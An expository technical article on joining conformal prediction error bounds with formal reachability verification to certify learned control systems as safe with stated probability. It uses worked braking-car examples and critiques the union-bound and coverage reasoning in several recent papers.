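# Combining conformal error bounds with formal verification to claim that a learned system is safe with a stated probability

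## Formal verification and conformal prediction: what each can prove

Engineers now build cars, aircraft and robots around components that learned their behaviour from data, most often neural networks. Nobody can write down in advance everything such a component will do, so the usual methods for proving a machine safe do not apply to it directly. One response is to combine formal verification with conformal prediction. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to bound the next error, with a stated probability that the bound holds. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe as long as its learned component's error stays within some bound, and calibration on past data shows how likely the error is to stay within it. Together, these results support the claim that the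 system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is the largest probability of failure that the claim allows.

The two halves of a composite claim are different kinds of statement and can be wrong in different ways. They are easier to examine separately with a single system as an example.

### A control loop with a learned part

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe such a system with four equations, where k counts time steps:

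- zₖ = p(xₖ): the sensor p turns the state xₖ (positions, speeds) into a measurement zₖ, such as a camera image.
- yₖ = nn(zₖ): a neural network nn turns the measurement into an estimate yₖ of something the controller needs.
- uₖ = h(yₖ): the controller h turns the estimate into a command uₖ.
- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ): the dynamics f, the physics of the machine, turn the old state and the command into the next state.

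One complete execution over a fixed number of steps T is a run.

For example, a car drives at 10 m/s towards an obstacle that is initially 40 m away. Every 0.1 s, a network estimates the distance from a camera image. Once an estimate is 15 m or less, the car brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops, which takes 2 s and 10 m. The dynamics are basic physics and the controller is a single comparison, so only the camera and the network are hard to reason about.

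Geng and colleagues put all of that difficulty into one term. They write the network's output as

yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ,

where g(xₖ) is the true value of the quantity (here the distance) and vₖ is the error. The equation assumes nothing, since vₖ is simply whatever is left after subtracting the truth from the estimate. The error may depend on the state, on the weather or on the previous error. The substance comes in with a bound on vₖ. In the car's case the bound that matters is 4 m. If no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than that, then at 11 m from the obstacle the estimate is at most 15 m, the car is braking by then, and it stops with at least 1 m to spare.

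### What a proof covers

The argument just given is a small piece of formal verification. It covers every sequence of errors within the bound, including sequences nobody has observed. For systems too complicated to reason through by hand, one standard tool is the reachable set, which is proved to contain every state the system can be in at a given time under the stated assumptions. A verifier starts from a set of initial states and a bound b on the error size, computes a reachable set for each step up to T, and checks that none contains an unsafe state.

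For the car, suppose the error lies anywhere between −4 m and +4 m. The car then starts braking at some point between 2.1 s, when it is 19 m from the obstacle, and 2.9 s, when it is 11 m away. The reachable set is a single point until 2.1 s and then spreads. At 2.9 s it ranges from a car that has been braking for 0.8 s and is 12.6 m away at 6 m/s to a car that is 11 m away and still travelling at 10 m/s, with seven possible states in between. From 4.9 s onwards the car is stationary in every state in the set, between 1 m and 9 m from the obstacle. None of these sets contains a collision, which completes the proof.

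Real systems start from a continuum of states and have nonlinear dynamics, so a tool cannot list the possibilities. Instead, it pushes a whole set through the loop. It applies g, widens the result by b on each side, passes it through h and then f, and encloses the outcome in a shape that a computer can handle. Geng and colleagues use Taylor models, which replace a function on some domain with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the difference. For example, on the domain from 0 to 0.5, sin x always lies within x + [−0.021, 0]. The enclosure always contains the true set, so a verdict of "safe" is sound. A verdict of "possibly unsafe" may only mean that the enclosures are too loose, and they tend to get looser because the excess from each step carries into the next.

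The same kind of analysis can handle neural networks when their inputs are simple. Verifying them is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. Lindemann and Deshmukh's tutorial slides, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the resulting choice between techniques that scale poorly and relaxations that are overly conservative. Even so, researchers have verified small learned controllers for braking, racing and aircraft collision avoidance.

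Camera images present a different problem, which a faster computer would not solve. To prove something about the network's output for every image of an obstacle 20 m away, the verifier needs a mathematical description of that set of images, and nobody has one. Geng and colleagues review the candidate models. Physical models, such as the pinhole camera or ray tracing for LiDAR (a laser range sensor), are tractable but miss much of what real sensors do, such as when a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface. Generative networks can imitate more of this behavior, but pixel-level proofs scale badly to closed-loop systems, and they would apply only to the generated images, which may not resemble what a sensor records on the road.

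Replacing p and nn with "truth plus bounded error" gets around the missing description, because the verifier then needs only the error bound b. An engineer can pick b by hand, and the proof will be valid for errors within that bound, but it doesn't establish whether the real network's error ever exceeds b.

### From past errors to a bound on the next one

Conformal prediction supplies b from data. The version that nearly everyone in this field uses is split conformal prediction, which goes as follows:

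1. Train the estimator on one set of runs, then leave it unchanged.
2. Record N further runs that played no part in the training, together with the true values of the quantity it estimates.
3. Reduce each of these calibration runs to a nonconformity score, a single number that measures how wrong the estimator was. For the car it could be the largest amount by which any estimate in the run exceeded the true distance.
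4. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest.
5. Take the score in position ⌈(N+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". Call it q.

The score of a new run is then at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. With N = 99 and δ = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores, because 100 × 0.95 = 95. If that score is 3.6 m, the largest overestimate in the next run is at most 3.6 m with probability at least 0.95.

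The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of the N calibration scores and the new score stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are too, although they are not independent, since an ace dealt first makes a second ace less likely. Successive camera frames from one drive are generally not exchangeable, because the car is nearer the obstacle in the later ones, which is one reason to calibrate on whole runs. Training runs are not exchangeable with fresh runs either, because the network has already fitted them and its errors there are likely to be smaller. Step 2 uses held-out runs for this reason.

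The proof is short, and *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the main survey of the area, gives it in full. Let R₀ be the score of the new run and r the position ⌈(N+1)(1−δ)⌉, and suppose first that no two scores are equal. By exchangeability, when R₀ is ranked together with the N calibration scores, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to N + 1, so it ranks r or lower with probability r/(N+1).

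R₀ ranks r or lower exactly when R₀ ≤ q. If R₀ ranks r or lower, at most r − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so q, the r-th smallest calibration score, lies above it. If R₀ ranks higher than r, at least r calibration scores lie below it, including q. So R₀ ≤ q with probability exactly r/(N+1), which is at least 1 − δ because r was rounded up. Equal scores can only raise this probability. In the worked case, it is 95/100.

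The guarantee fails without the "+1" in the formula. With N = 100, the plain 95 per cent point of the sample is the 95th smallest score, which by the rank argument has coverage 95/101, or about 0.941. The correct position is the 96th, with coverage 96/101, or about 0.950. When the formula gives a position beyond N, q is infinite. For δ = 0.05 this happens with fewer than 19 calibration runs. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage is at most 1 − δ + 1/(N+1), so the bound is only slightly conservative.

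The argument does not depend on the network's architecture, the accuracy of its estimates or the shape of the error distribution. A bad estimator still gets a valid bound, though a large one. This generality is the method's main attraction for learned components, but the guarantee depends entirely on exchangeability.

Lindemann and colleagues check the theorem in a simulation where a robot must reach two locations that it can only estimate from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two location errors, and δ is 0.05. They drew a fresh calibration set and one new case 500 times. The bound held in 96.3 per cent of these trials with 100 calibration samples, 94.7 per cent with 500 and 95.7 per cent with 1,000. These figures agree with the theory, since chance alone moves them by about a percentage point. However, every sample came from the same distribution, so the trials confirm the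 arithmetic but don't test how often exchangeability holds outside a simulator. As in these trials, the probability is an average over draws of both the calibration runs and the new run (a marginal guarantee), which is weaker than a guarantee for the one calibration sample an engineer has.

### Every case, or most cases

Lindemann and colleagues compare the two guarantees for a single network. The classical guarantee is that *every* input satisfying one condition produces an output satisfying another. The statistical guarantee is that an input *drawn from a given distribution* produces such an output with probability at least 1 − δ. The classical guarantee requires a description of the inputs, whereas the statistical one requires only samples of them.

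Neither guarantee implies the other. The proof about the braking car stays correct even if the real network overestimates the distance by 6 m in half of all drives, because those drives fall outside its assumption. Conversely, a network might be wrong by at most 1 m except when the obstacle is a white lorry, when it is wrong by 30 m. If white lorries turn up in one drive in a hundred, calibration at δ = 0.05 will very probably return a bound of 1 m or less. The guarantee will be true, even though the bound fails whenever the obstacle is a white lorry. The failures that δ permits may be concentrated in particular conditions of use, and an adversary who can choose the conditions can aim for them.

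The "every" statement implies the "most" statement in one case. If all the runs that occur in practice satisfy the proof's assumptions, then safety holds with probability one, whatever the distribution. But whether they do is a fact about the world, which the proof cannot establish.

The statistical guarantee also has a weak point, which is the choice of distribution. In another of the survey's examples, a small network predicts where a robot will be ten steps ahead, and the question is whether the prediction falls inside a certain disc, which would make the score negative. At δ = 0.05, the calibrated bounds averaged −0.51, −0.75 and −0.81 for 100, 500 and 1,000 samples, which counts as a yes. But the survey chose the distribution of starting positions, headings and speeds, and a different choice could give a different answer for the same network. The survey advises readers to check whether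 a distribution arises naturally from the problem or was constructed, for instance by sampling uniformly over a set of inputs. With uniform sampling, "95 per cent" means 95 per cent of the set's volume, which may have little to do with how often anything happens on a road.

Researchers do not all agree that conformal prediction is a formal method. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) require a formal method to produce something that an independent tool could check, such as a derivation or a counterexample, and they admit conformal prediction only as a boundary case. An independent tool can recompute a quantile from stored scores, but it cannot check that the next run will be exchangeable with the recorded ones. A proof checker likewise cannot check that the model matches the car.

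### Where the combination came from

Lindemann and colleagues trace conformal prediction to Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who developed it as a general statistical tool with no connection to control. Verification already had its own statistical method, statistical model checking, which samples complete runs and counts how many violate the specification.

According to the survey, conformal prediction was first used in reachability analysis to calibrate a learned predictor of whether a run from a given starting state would be unsafe. This gave a probability but no reachable set that a controller or a later proof could use. Other groups then obtained probabilistic reachable sets by analysing a neural network in place of the unknown system. Work on perception instead calibrated an estimator's error at each point of a grid over the state space and relied on the continuity of the sensor and estimator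 to cover the points in between. Continuity is a demanding assumption for a camera, because a small movement can reveal an object hidden behind another.

Geng and colleagues analyze the known parts of the loop symbolically and use data only for the perception error. They tested the approach on Mountain Car, a standard control benchmark, with a network estimating the car's position from images, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. Their reachability step is an ordinary worst-case computation, and probability enters only through the bound on vₖ that it takes as input.

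## How a proof and a calibrated bound are joined

### The joining theorem

Suppose a verifier has proved that a system is safe on every run in which its learned component's error stays within a bound b at every step. Suppose also that b has been calibrated so that, on one new run, the error exceeds b at some step with probability at most δ. Then, by the joining theorem, the new run is unsafe with probability at most δ.

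To prove it, write U for the event that the run is unsafe and B for the event that some error in it exceeds b. If B does not happen, the verifier's proof applies and the run is safe. So every unsafe run is also a bound-breaking run, or U ⊆ B in symbols, and an event cannot be more probable than one that contains it:

P(U) ≤ P(B) ≤ δ.

The argument requires no independence assumption, so the errors may depend on one another, on the state or on the weather. But the proof and the calibration must concern the same error, the same bound and the same closed loop. This condition is easy to break without noticing. If engineers retune the controller after calibration, the car passes through different states, the camera records different scenes, and the old scores no longer describe the errors of the new loop. Geng and colleagues therefore collect their calibration runs under the controller they verify.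 The bound must also hold at all steps of a run simultaneously, which is harder to achieve than a separate bound at each step.

The paper's version of the theorem concerns reachable sets. A state can leave its reachable set at step k only if some error at step k or earlier exceeded its bound. All the errors stay within their bounds with probability at least 1 − δ, so the whole run stays inside the computed sets with at least that probability. If the sets do not touch an unsafe region, the run avoids that region with at least the same probability.

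The starting state, the noise during the run, and the sample of calibration runs are all random. The theorem of Geng and colleagues covers only the first two, because it treats the bound as a fixed number that holds for new runs with probability 1 − δ. A calibrated bound has that property only on average over calibration samples, because the conformal guarantee is marginal. If we repeatedly collected calibration runs, computed the bound, ran the verifier, and operated the system once whenever the verdict was "safe", the verdict would be "safe" and the run would then fail in at most a share δ of all repetitions. This is weaker than a failure rate of at most δ among approved systems, because a poor system that is approved only when the errors in its calibration sample are unusually small can fail more often than that.

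### The braking example in full

The car brakes when it estimates that the obstacle is 15 m away or less. It needs 10 m to stop and travels 1 m between estimates. Suppose no estimate exceeds the true distance by more than e. The car then brakes at the first estimate made within 15 m − e of the obstacle, if not before. In the worst case, it makes one estimate just before reaching that distance and starts braking at the next, slightly more than 14 m − e from the obstacle. It therefore stops in time if e is at most 4 m, which is the braking threshold minus the stopping distance and the distance between estimates (15 − 10 − 1).

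Underestimates only make the car brake earlier, so safety doesn't require a bound on them. A network that always reported 0 m would keep the car safe, but the car would never reach its destination. The score is therefore the largest overestimate in the run.

With 999 calibration runs and δ = 0.01, the rank formula gives position 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest score is 3.1 m, the largest overestimate in the next run is at most 3.1 m with probability at least 0.99. Since 3.1 m is less than 4 m, the proof covers every run within that bound, so the car stops in time with probability at least 0.99.

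The true risk may be far below 1 per cent. Nine calibration runs scored above 3.1 m, but any that scored 4 m or less were safe by the proof, and most runs above 4 m are probably safe too. The car starts 40 m away and moves 1 m between estimates, so it reaches the obstacle only if the estimates at 15, 14, 13, 12 and 11 m all exceed 15 m, which requires five consecutive overestimates of more than 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 m respectively. A large overestimate at 11 m does no harm if the car is already braking, and an overestimate of 20 m has no effect when the obstacle is 35 m away.

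U can thus be a small part of B, and the theorem does not show how small. An engineer can partly reduce the difference by choosing a better score. The proof uses only the estimates made within the last 15 m, so scoring the runs on those alone would often give a smaller bound from the same data.

### Calibrating first or proving first

Most researchers in this area calibrate before they verify. The engineer chooses δ, computes the bound and gives it to the verifier. If the verdict is "possibly unsafe", the engineer can try a better network, a tighter analysis or a larger δ. Each attempt can take a long time. For their one-tenth-scale racing car, Geng and colleagues needed 212.5 hours to verify 50 time steps, or five seconds of driving, with the configuration that gave the smallest reachable sets.

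The proof can also come first in the braking example. The 4 m tolerance came from the physics, before anyone looked at data, so calibration only has to check whether the worst overestimate in each run exceeded 4 m. If it did in 2 of the 999 runs, a standard confidence limit for a proportion puts the probability of exceeding 4 m below about 0.63 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Calibrating first gave 1 per cent from the same runs because it fixed δ and left the margin between 3.1 m and 4 m unused. Proving first also gives the people who train the network a target for its worst overestimate.

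A tolerance is harder to compute than this example suggests. A verifier normally checks whether one given bound is safe, so finding the largest safe bound takes repeated runs. When the component estimates several quantities, there may be no single largest bound. A car may be safe with a distance error of up to 4 m if its speed estimate is exact, but only up to 2 m if the speed estimate is also off. Someone has to decide how much error to allow in each estimate.

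### Where to cut the system

The theorem works for any part of the loop, not just perception, that an engineer replaces with something simpler, provided that calibration bounds the difference between the original and its replacement. Ivan Ruchkin, who co-authored both the perception work above and the controller work below, leads a research group at the University of Florida that calls the choice between perception and control the "decisive question".

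Splitting the system at perception, as in the braking example, requires a network whose output has a physical meaning, recorded true values to compare it with, and a controller simple enough to analyse. Many learned systems don't meet the first requirement. For example, an end-to-end controller turns an image directly into a steering or motor command, without producing a distance estimate to check.

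Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, cut the loop at the controller's output instead. They start with a large convolutional network that receives a 64 × 64 image and a velocity. They then train small networks, with two layers of 20 neurons each, to imitate its commands from the true state. A verifier can handle the small networks, and conformal prediction bounds how far they are from the large one. The paper compares two ways to measure the gap:

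- The distance between runs. Start both systems from the same state and record the largest distance between their states at any one time. After calibration, compute the small controller's reachable sets and widen each of them by the bound.
- The difference between commands. Record the largest difference between the two controllers' commands during a run. After calibration, widen the small controller's range of commands by the bound at every step and push the result through the dynamics.

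The tests used several small controllers on each of three standard control benchmarks: an inverted pendulum, Mountain Car and a cart balancing a pole. The methods had to certify that the system would be in a goal region after 20 to 60 steps, with δ = 0.05. The experimenters divided the starting states into small cells and called a cell truly safe if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal. The table gives the percentage of truly safe cells that each method certified. Its last column is a statistical baseline that used the same data without reachability analysis.

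| Benchmark | Distance between runs | Difference between commands | Conformal prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 79.4 | 40.5 | 65.6 |
| Mountain Car | 72.1 | 26.6 | 46.9 |
| Cart and pole | 74.5 | 72.4 | 67.0 |

Adding a proof to the statistics improved the result in all three benchmarks when the bound covered the distance between runs, but worsened it in two of the three when the bound covered the difference between commands. A bound on commands enters the analysis at every step, so its effects accumulate, while a bound on the distance between runs enters only once, at the end. However, bounding the distance between runs requires calibration data that include complete runs of the real system, including its dynamics, and leaves less for the proof to establish.

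*Bridging Dimensions* also claims more in its theorems than the data support. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the widened sets contain the runs from all starting states, but calibration covers only one randomly drawn start. Suppose the gap is small from 97 per cent of starting states and enormous from the other 3 per cent. With 60 calibration runs per region, as in the experiments, the bound is the 58th smallest score. It is small whenever at most two of the 60 runs begin in the bad 3 per cent, which happens about 73 per cent of the time. In each of those cases, the widened sets miss some runs.

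The claim about a single new run still holds, even after the division into regions, because a run begins in only one region and only that region's bound has to hold for it. The experiments are consistent with this weaker claim. In Mountain Car, 97.9 per cent of the cells certified by the distance between runs were actually safe, which is above 95 per cent, but about one certified cell in fifty was unsafe.

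The method also partly follows the approach of proving first. Geng and colleagues set a target for the gap in advance, though the engineer chooses this target rather than deriving it from a proof. Where a region misses the target, they split the region, retrain the small controllers and calibrate again. Repeated calibration biases the bound downward, because each retry is another chance to get a low bound by luck. Calibrating once more on fresh runs after the last retraining would remove this bias.

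The loop can also be cut at the camera. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a generative network that produces images from a state and a random vector. The paper assumes every real image lies within a distance ε of some generated image, and the verifier allows for that distance. Because ε is assumed rather than calibrated, the final probability does not account for the risk that a real image lies further away.

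The remaining place to cut is the dynamics. If nobody has equations for how the machine moves, a learned model can predict its future states, and calibration can bound the distance between the predicted and actual states. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. The real dynamics may be random, because the calibrated bound covers both that randomness and the model's errors. However, the controller must observe the state perfectly, whereas a perception cut allows for errors in observation but assumes the dynamics are known.

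### When the proof works from only some starting states

For each starting state, the 2026 method predicts the next K states, surrounds each prediction with its calibrated error bound, and checks that none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state. The check usually succeeds from some starting states and fails from others, so the joining theorem has to allow for both outcomes.

Let V be the probability that a new run starts in a state from which the check succeeds. Let α be the probability that a run breaks the error bound; the δ of the whole claim will now be larger than α. An unsafe run must either have started in an unverified state or have broken the bound. By the union bound, the probability of one or the other is at most (1 − V) + α, so

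P(safe) ≥ V − α.

Ma and colleagues multiply instead. They sample N starting states, find that a fraction V̂ of them pass the check, and state that

P(safe) ≥ (V̂ − √(ln(2/β) / 2N)) × (1 − α) × (1 − β).

The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between a sample fraction and the true one. With probability at least 1 − β over the sample, V is at least V̂ minus the square-root term.

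The factor 1 − α would be correct if starting in a verified state and breaking the bound were independent events, or if the bound held with probability 1 − α from every starting state. The theorem explicitly assumes the second condition. But calibration on randomly drawn starting states shows only that the bound holds with probability 1 − α averaged over starting states, so failures could still be concentrated in the verified ones.

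A variation on the braking car shows the difference. Suppose 80 per cent of drives begin at 10 m/s and the rest at 11 m/s, and calibration at α = 0.1 gives a bound of 3.1 m. At 11 m/s the car needs 11²/(2 × 5) = 12.1 m to stop and covers 1.1 m between estimates, so its tolerance is only 15 − 12.1 − 1.1 = 1.8 m. The proof succeeds for the slower drives and fails for the faster ones, so V is 0.8. Now suppose the network overestimates by 3 m in every fast drive, which is within the bound but causes a collision. Suppose also that the 10 per cent of drives that break the bound are all slow ones, with overestimates of 6 m, and that these also end in collisions. Then 70 per cent of drives are safe. Subtraction gives the correct figure, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70, while multiplication gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is too high.

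The product exceeds the difference by α(1 − V), so the mistake disappears when every starting state passes verification and grows as fewer do. The mistake also matters to an operator who starts only from verified states. In the example, 10 of every 80 slow drives end in a collision, a rate of 12.5 per cent rather than 10. In general, the rate can be as high as α/V. To bring it back to α, the engineer can fix the set of verified states, calibrate again on fresh runs that start there, and check that the new bound is no larger than the old one.

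The factor 1 − β is a separate problem. Hoeffding's inequality can fail when the sample of starting states is unlucky, and reducing the final number by 5 per cent does not guarantee that the bound holds for every sample. The 2025 paper by Ma and colleagues, from which the later paper borrows this step, omits this factor and states that its bound holds "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ plays the role of β.

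The two departures partly cancel in the published experiments, which used α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and N = 2,000, making the Hoeffding term 0.030. If every sampled start passes, the published formula gives 0.83, while subtraction gives 1 − 0.03 − 0.1 = 0.87, with 95 per cent confidence in the sample of starts. If half of them pass, the formula gives 0.40 and subtraction gives 0.37. The two agree when about 72 per cent pass. The published bound is lower than it needs to be when more starts pass, and too high when fewer do.

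### What the conformal reachability experiments found

The 2026 paper also trains the controllers it verifies. Its training method, ReCORS, rewards a controller for performing its task and penalises it when the predicted states, widened by an estimate of their uncertainty, come too close to an unsafe region. Training begins with a short horizon K and extends it as the controller improves. After training, the paper calibrates on 1,000 runs and checks 2,000 new ones.

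Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning in seven settings, applying the same verification to every method. The settings were a cart and pole, lane following, drones in two and three dimensions, a two-dimensional drone that must keep its distance from moving obstacles, and two tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, one of which gives the controller 72 input values.

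On the cart and pole, none of the five had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second of motion). ReCORS kept a guarantee that was high relative to the formula's ceiling of 0.83 through at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). A guarantee near 0.83 is enough to rank training methods, but it would still permit a failure in about one run out of six. Most of the gap between the ceiling and 1 comes from choosing α = 0.1. A smaller α would raise the ceiling but widen the error bounds.

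In the drone settings, some older methods matched ReCORS on verified safety, but only because their drones learned to stay roughly in place, which earned almost no reward. In other settings, several older methods earned more reward than ReCORS but were much less safe. ReCORS also had few violations in simulations that ran far past the verified horizon, though no guarantee covers those later steps.

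## Bounding the error over a whole run

The joining theorem requires an error bound that holds at every step of a run at once, but calibrating each step separately gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose an engineer applies the rank formula to the errors at step k from all the calibration runs. The result, bₖ, bounds the error at step k of the next run with probability at least 1 − δ. Repeating this for every step produces T separate guarantees, but none of them limits how often a run has an error above its bound at one or more steps.

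Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026), in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*, call the weaker property sample-wise coverage and the property that a proof needs trajectory-wise coverage. If eₖ is the size of the error at step k, they are:

- Sample-wise: for each k separately, P(eₖ ≤ bₖ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Trajectory-wise: P(eₖ ≤ bₖ for every k from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ.

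The probability that every bound holds throughout a run depends on whether the failures cluster in the same runs. Suppose a run has T = 90 steps and the bound at each step fails in exactly 5 per cent of runs (δ = 0.05). If all the failures fall in the same runs, 95 per cent of runs have none. If they occur independently, the share of runs with none is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1 per cent. Per-step calibration can give the same bounds in both cases, but the safety proof covers only the runs without a failure.

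### A share of δ for each step

One remedy is to calibrate each step at δ/T instead of δ. By the union bound,

P(eₖ > bₖ for some k) ≤ T × δ/T = δ.

This works however the errors depend on one another, but it needs a lot of data. As Lindemann and colleagues note, the rank formula gives a finite bound only if N ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. For δ = 0.05, that means at least 19 runs. With 90 steps, each step's share of δ is 0.05/90, or 1/1,800, and the minimum rises to 1,799 runs. With that many runs, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step, so a single bad run can determine it.

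The bounds are also looser than they need to be. The union bound is exact only if no run fails at more than one step, but errors tend to persist. A network that misjudges the distance in one frame will often misjudge it in the next. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, measured the effect on two prediction tasks with δ = 0.05. One network predicted a simulated pedestrian's position at 20 moments over the next 2.5 seconds, and another predicted a simulated F16 fighter jet's altitude at 25 moments. The union bound covered 99.45 per cent of the pedestrian runs and 99.3 per cent of the F16 runs, so the failure rates were about a ninth and a seventh of the 5 per cent allowed.

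How much the union bound enlarges the regions depends on the tail of the error distribution, because calibrating at δ/T means covering much rarer errors than calibrating at δ. Cleaveland and colleagues found that it enlarged the pedestrian regions more than the F16 regions, and they suspect this is because the pedestrian errors have a longer tail.

### One score for the whole run

The braking example avoided the union bound by scoring each run on its largest overestimate. In general, let the score be

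R = the largest of e₁, e₂ and so on up to step T,

and let q be its calibrated bound. The largest error is at most q exactly when every error is at most q, so one application of the conformal theorem gives P(eₖ ≤ q for every k) ≥ 1 − δ. The minimum is now 19 runs, whatever the length of the run. That is only the point at which the bound becomes finite, and a calibration set that small gives a bound whose real failure rate varies widely from sample to sample.

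The disadvantage is that q is the same at every step. In the tasks Cleaveland and colleagues studied, predictions get worse further ahead. The last few steps therefore determine q, and the bound at the first step is far too large.

To let the bound vary, they multiply each error by a weight wₖ before taking the maximum:

R = the largest of the products wₖeₖ.

If C is the calibrated bound on this score, then with probability at least 1 − δ, eₖ ≤ C/wₖ at every step. Suppose a run has two steps, with errors of about 1 m at the first and 4 m at the second. Equal weights of 0.5 give C = 2 and a bound of 4 m at both steps. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give C = 0.8 and bounds of 1 m and 4 m.

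Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the 1 − δ quantile of R over a set of runs reserved for this step. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. Without a fixed total, the optimiser could reduce C by scaling down all the weights, which would leave the bounds C/wₖ unchanged. For the pedestrians they fitted the weights on 50 runs, and each fit took about 0.2 seconds. Average coverage over 100 trials was 95.58 per cent for the pedestrians and 95.3 per cent for the jet, against a target of 95 per cent, and the regions were smaller than with the union bound. Ma and colleagues use these weights in the conformal reachability method described earlier.

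Subtracting an offset is an alternative to multiplying by a weight. Pang and Margellos (2025), in *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error*, use the largest value of eₖ − rₖ as the score, so a calibrated bound q on the score gives a bound of q + rₖ on the error at step k. To choose the offsets, they search for the smallest average radius that keeps the required share of the reserved runs inside their regions from start to finish. The weighted quantile does not directly minimise this average. In four case studies, three of them synthetic, their regions were 14 to 17 per cent smaller than those of the best earlier method they tested, and the optimisation ran at least 14 times faster.

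Weisman and colleagues let the bounds differ between runs as well. They use Kalman filters, which continually estimate a system's state from noisy measurements, along with the uncertainty in that estimate. They then calibrate regions shaped by the estimated uncertainty. This suits a system that needs error bounds while it operates, but it is harder to use in a proof made in advance. A nonlinear filter's uncertainty estimate depends on the measurements it receives, so the verifier would have to model the filter too.

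### A bound for each region of the state space

Time predicts the size of an error well only if different runs meet the same conditions at the same time. Perception errors often depend more on where the system is and how it is moving. Camera images blur at high speed, for example, and some LiDAR reflections occur only at certain angles to a wall. If one car reaches a difficult corner ten steps after another, time-based bounds have to be large throughout those ten steps for both cars.

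Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore attach the bounds to regions of the state space. Geng and colleagues extended the method in the perception paper introduced earlier, which University of Florida's *New preprint* lists as submitted to a journal. They divide the state space into M regions that do not overlap and give each region i a failure budget δᵢ, with the budgets adding up to δ. Calibration then works as follows:

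1. For each calibration run that enters region i, record the largest error made while the state was in that region. If the run leaves and comes back, all its visits count towards the same score.
2. Apply the rank formula to these scores with δᵢ in place of δ, and call the result bᵢ.
3. Use bᵢ as the error bound whenever the state is in region i.

A new run exceeds bᵢ somewhere in region i with probability at most δᵢ. By the union bound, it exceeds the bound in at least one region with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂ + … = δ, as the joining theorem requires. Because the union is over regions instead of steps, a finite bound with seven regions, equal budgets and δ = 0.05 needs 139 scores in each region, compared with 1,799 runs for a union over 90 steps.

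Regions that few runs enter can still have too little data. If one run in ten enters a region whose budget is 0.01, collecting the 99 required scores takes about 990 runs. It would also be valid to give a score of zero to every run that stays out of the region, since such a run cannot exceed the region's bound. Then 99 runs in total would be enough.

Waite and colleagues give every region the same budget, δ/M. The later paper chooses the budgets along with the regions. Errors in a difficult region may have a long tail, so a larger budget there can shrink the bound considerably, while a smaller budget in an easy region may increase its bound only slightly.

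### Searching for the regions

Good regions are the ones that lead to small reachable sets, but a reachability analysis takes far too long to run for every candidate. Geng and colleagues instead minimise a quantity that is quick to compute. Each recorded state at step k contributes

γᵏ × nᵢ × bᵢ,

where i is the region containing the state, nᵢ is the number of recorded states in that region, and γ is slightly below 1 (0.9 for Mountain Car). The factor γᵏ makes early steps count for more. The number of visits enters twice, once through nᵢ and once because every visit adds its own term, so the search strongly favours tight bounds in busy regions.

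The regions are limited to boxes, formed by cutting each chosen dimension of the state space at a few points. A genetic algorithm searches for the cuts and the budgets. It starts with 1,000 random candidates. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with new candidates, made by mixing pairs of survivors and changing some of their values at random. Boxes that contain no data are merged into neighbouring ones, so every state the verifier might reach has a bound.

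The search and the calibration use different runs. Over 100 generations, the search tries about 51,000 candidates and keeps those with low bounds, so the winner partly reflects chance features of the search runs. It might place a cut so that a handful of large errors fall in one small region, with a budget just big enough to disregard them. In new runs, similar errors will also occur on the other side of the cut. The search runs therefore stay within the bounds more often than new runs do, and the two sets are not exchangeable.

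Fresh calibration runs avoid this problem. The regions do not depend on those runs, so the runs' scores remain exchangeable with the score of the next run. Pang and Margellos use this argument to prove that their offsets are valid, and it also applies to time weights. Badly chosen regions then give bounds that are large but still valid.

Using runs to fit the weights leaves fewer for calibration. Cleaveland and colleagues measured this trade-off on the F16 with 1,000 runs. Fitting the weights on 400 runs instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller, but raised the standard deviation of coverage between trials from about 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points.

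Geng and colleagues also calibrated versions with different numbers of regions and compared the resulting reachable sets. An engineer who picked the version with the smallest sets would have to recalibrate it on fresh runs, as with the repeated calibration in *Bridging Dimensions*.

### From regional bounds to reachable sets

Geng and colleagues then pass the bounds to Verisig, a reachability tool for systems that switch between modes of behaviour. For each region i, they add a transition between the dynamics and the controller. The transition applies only when the state lies in region i, and it replaces the true quantity g(x) with the interval from g(x) − bᵢ to g(x) + bᵢ. Verisig then runs its usual worst-case analysis, and the error interval makes the reachable set wider.

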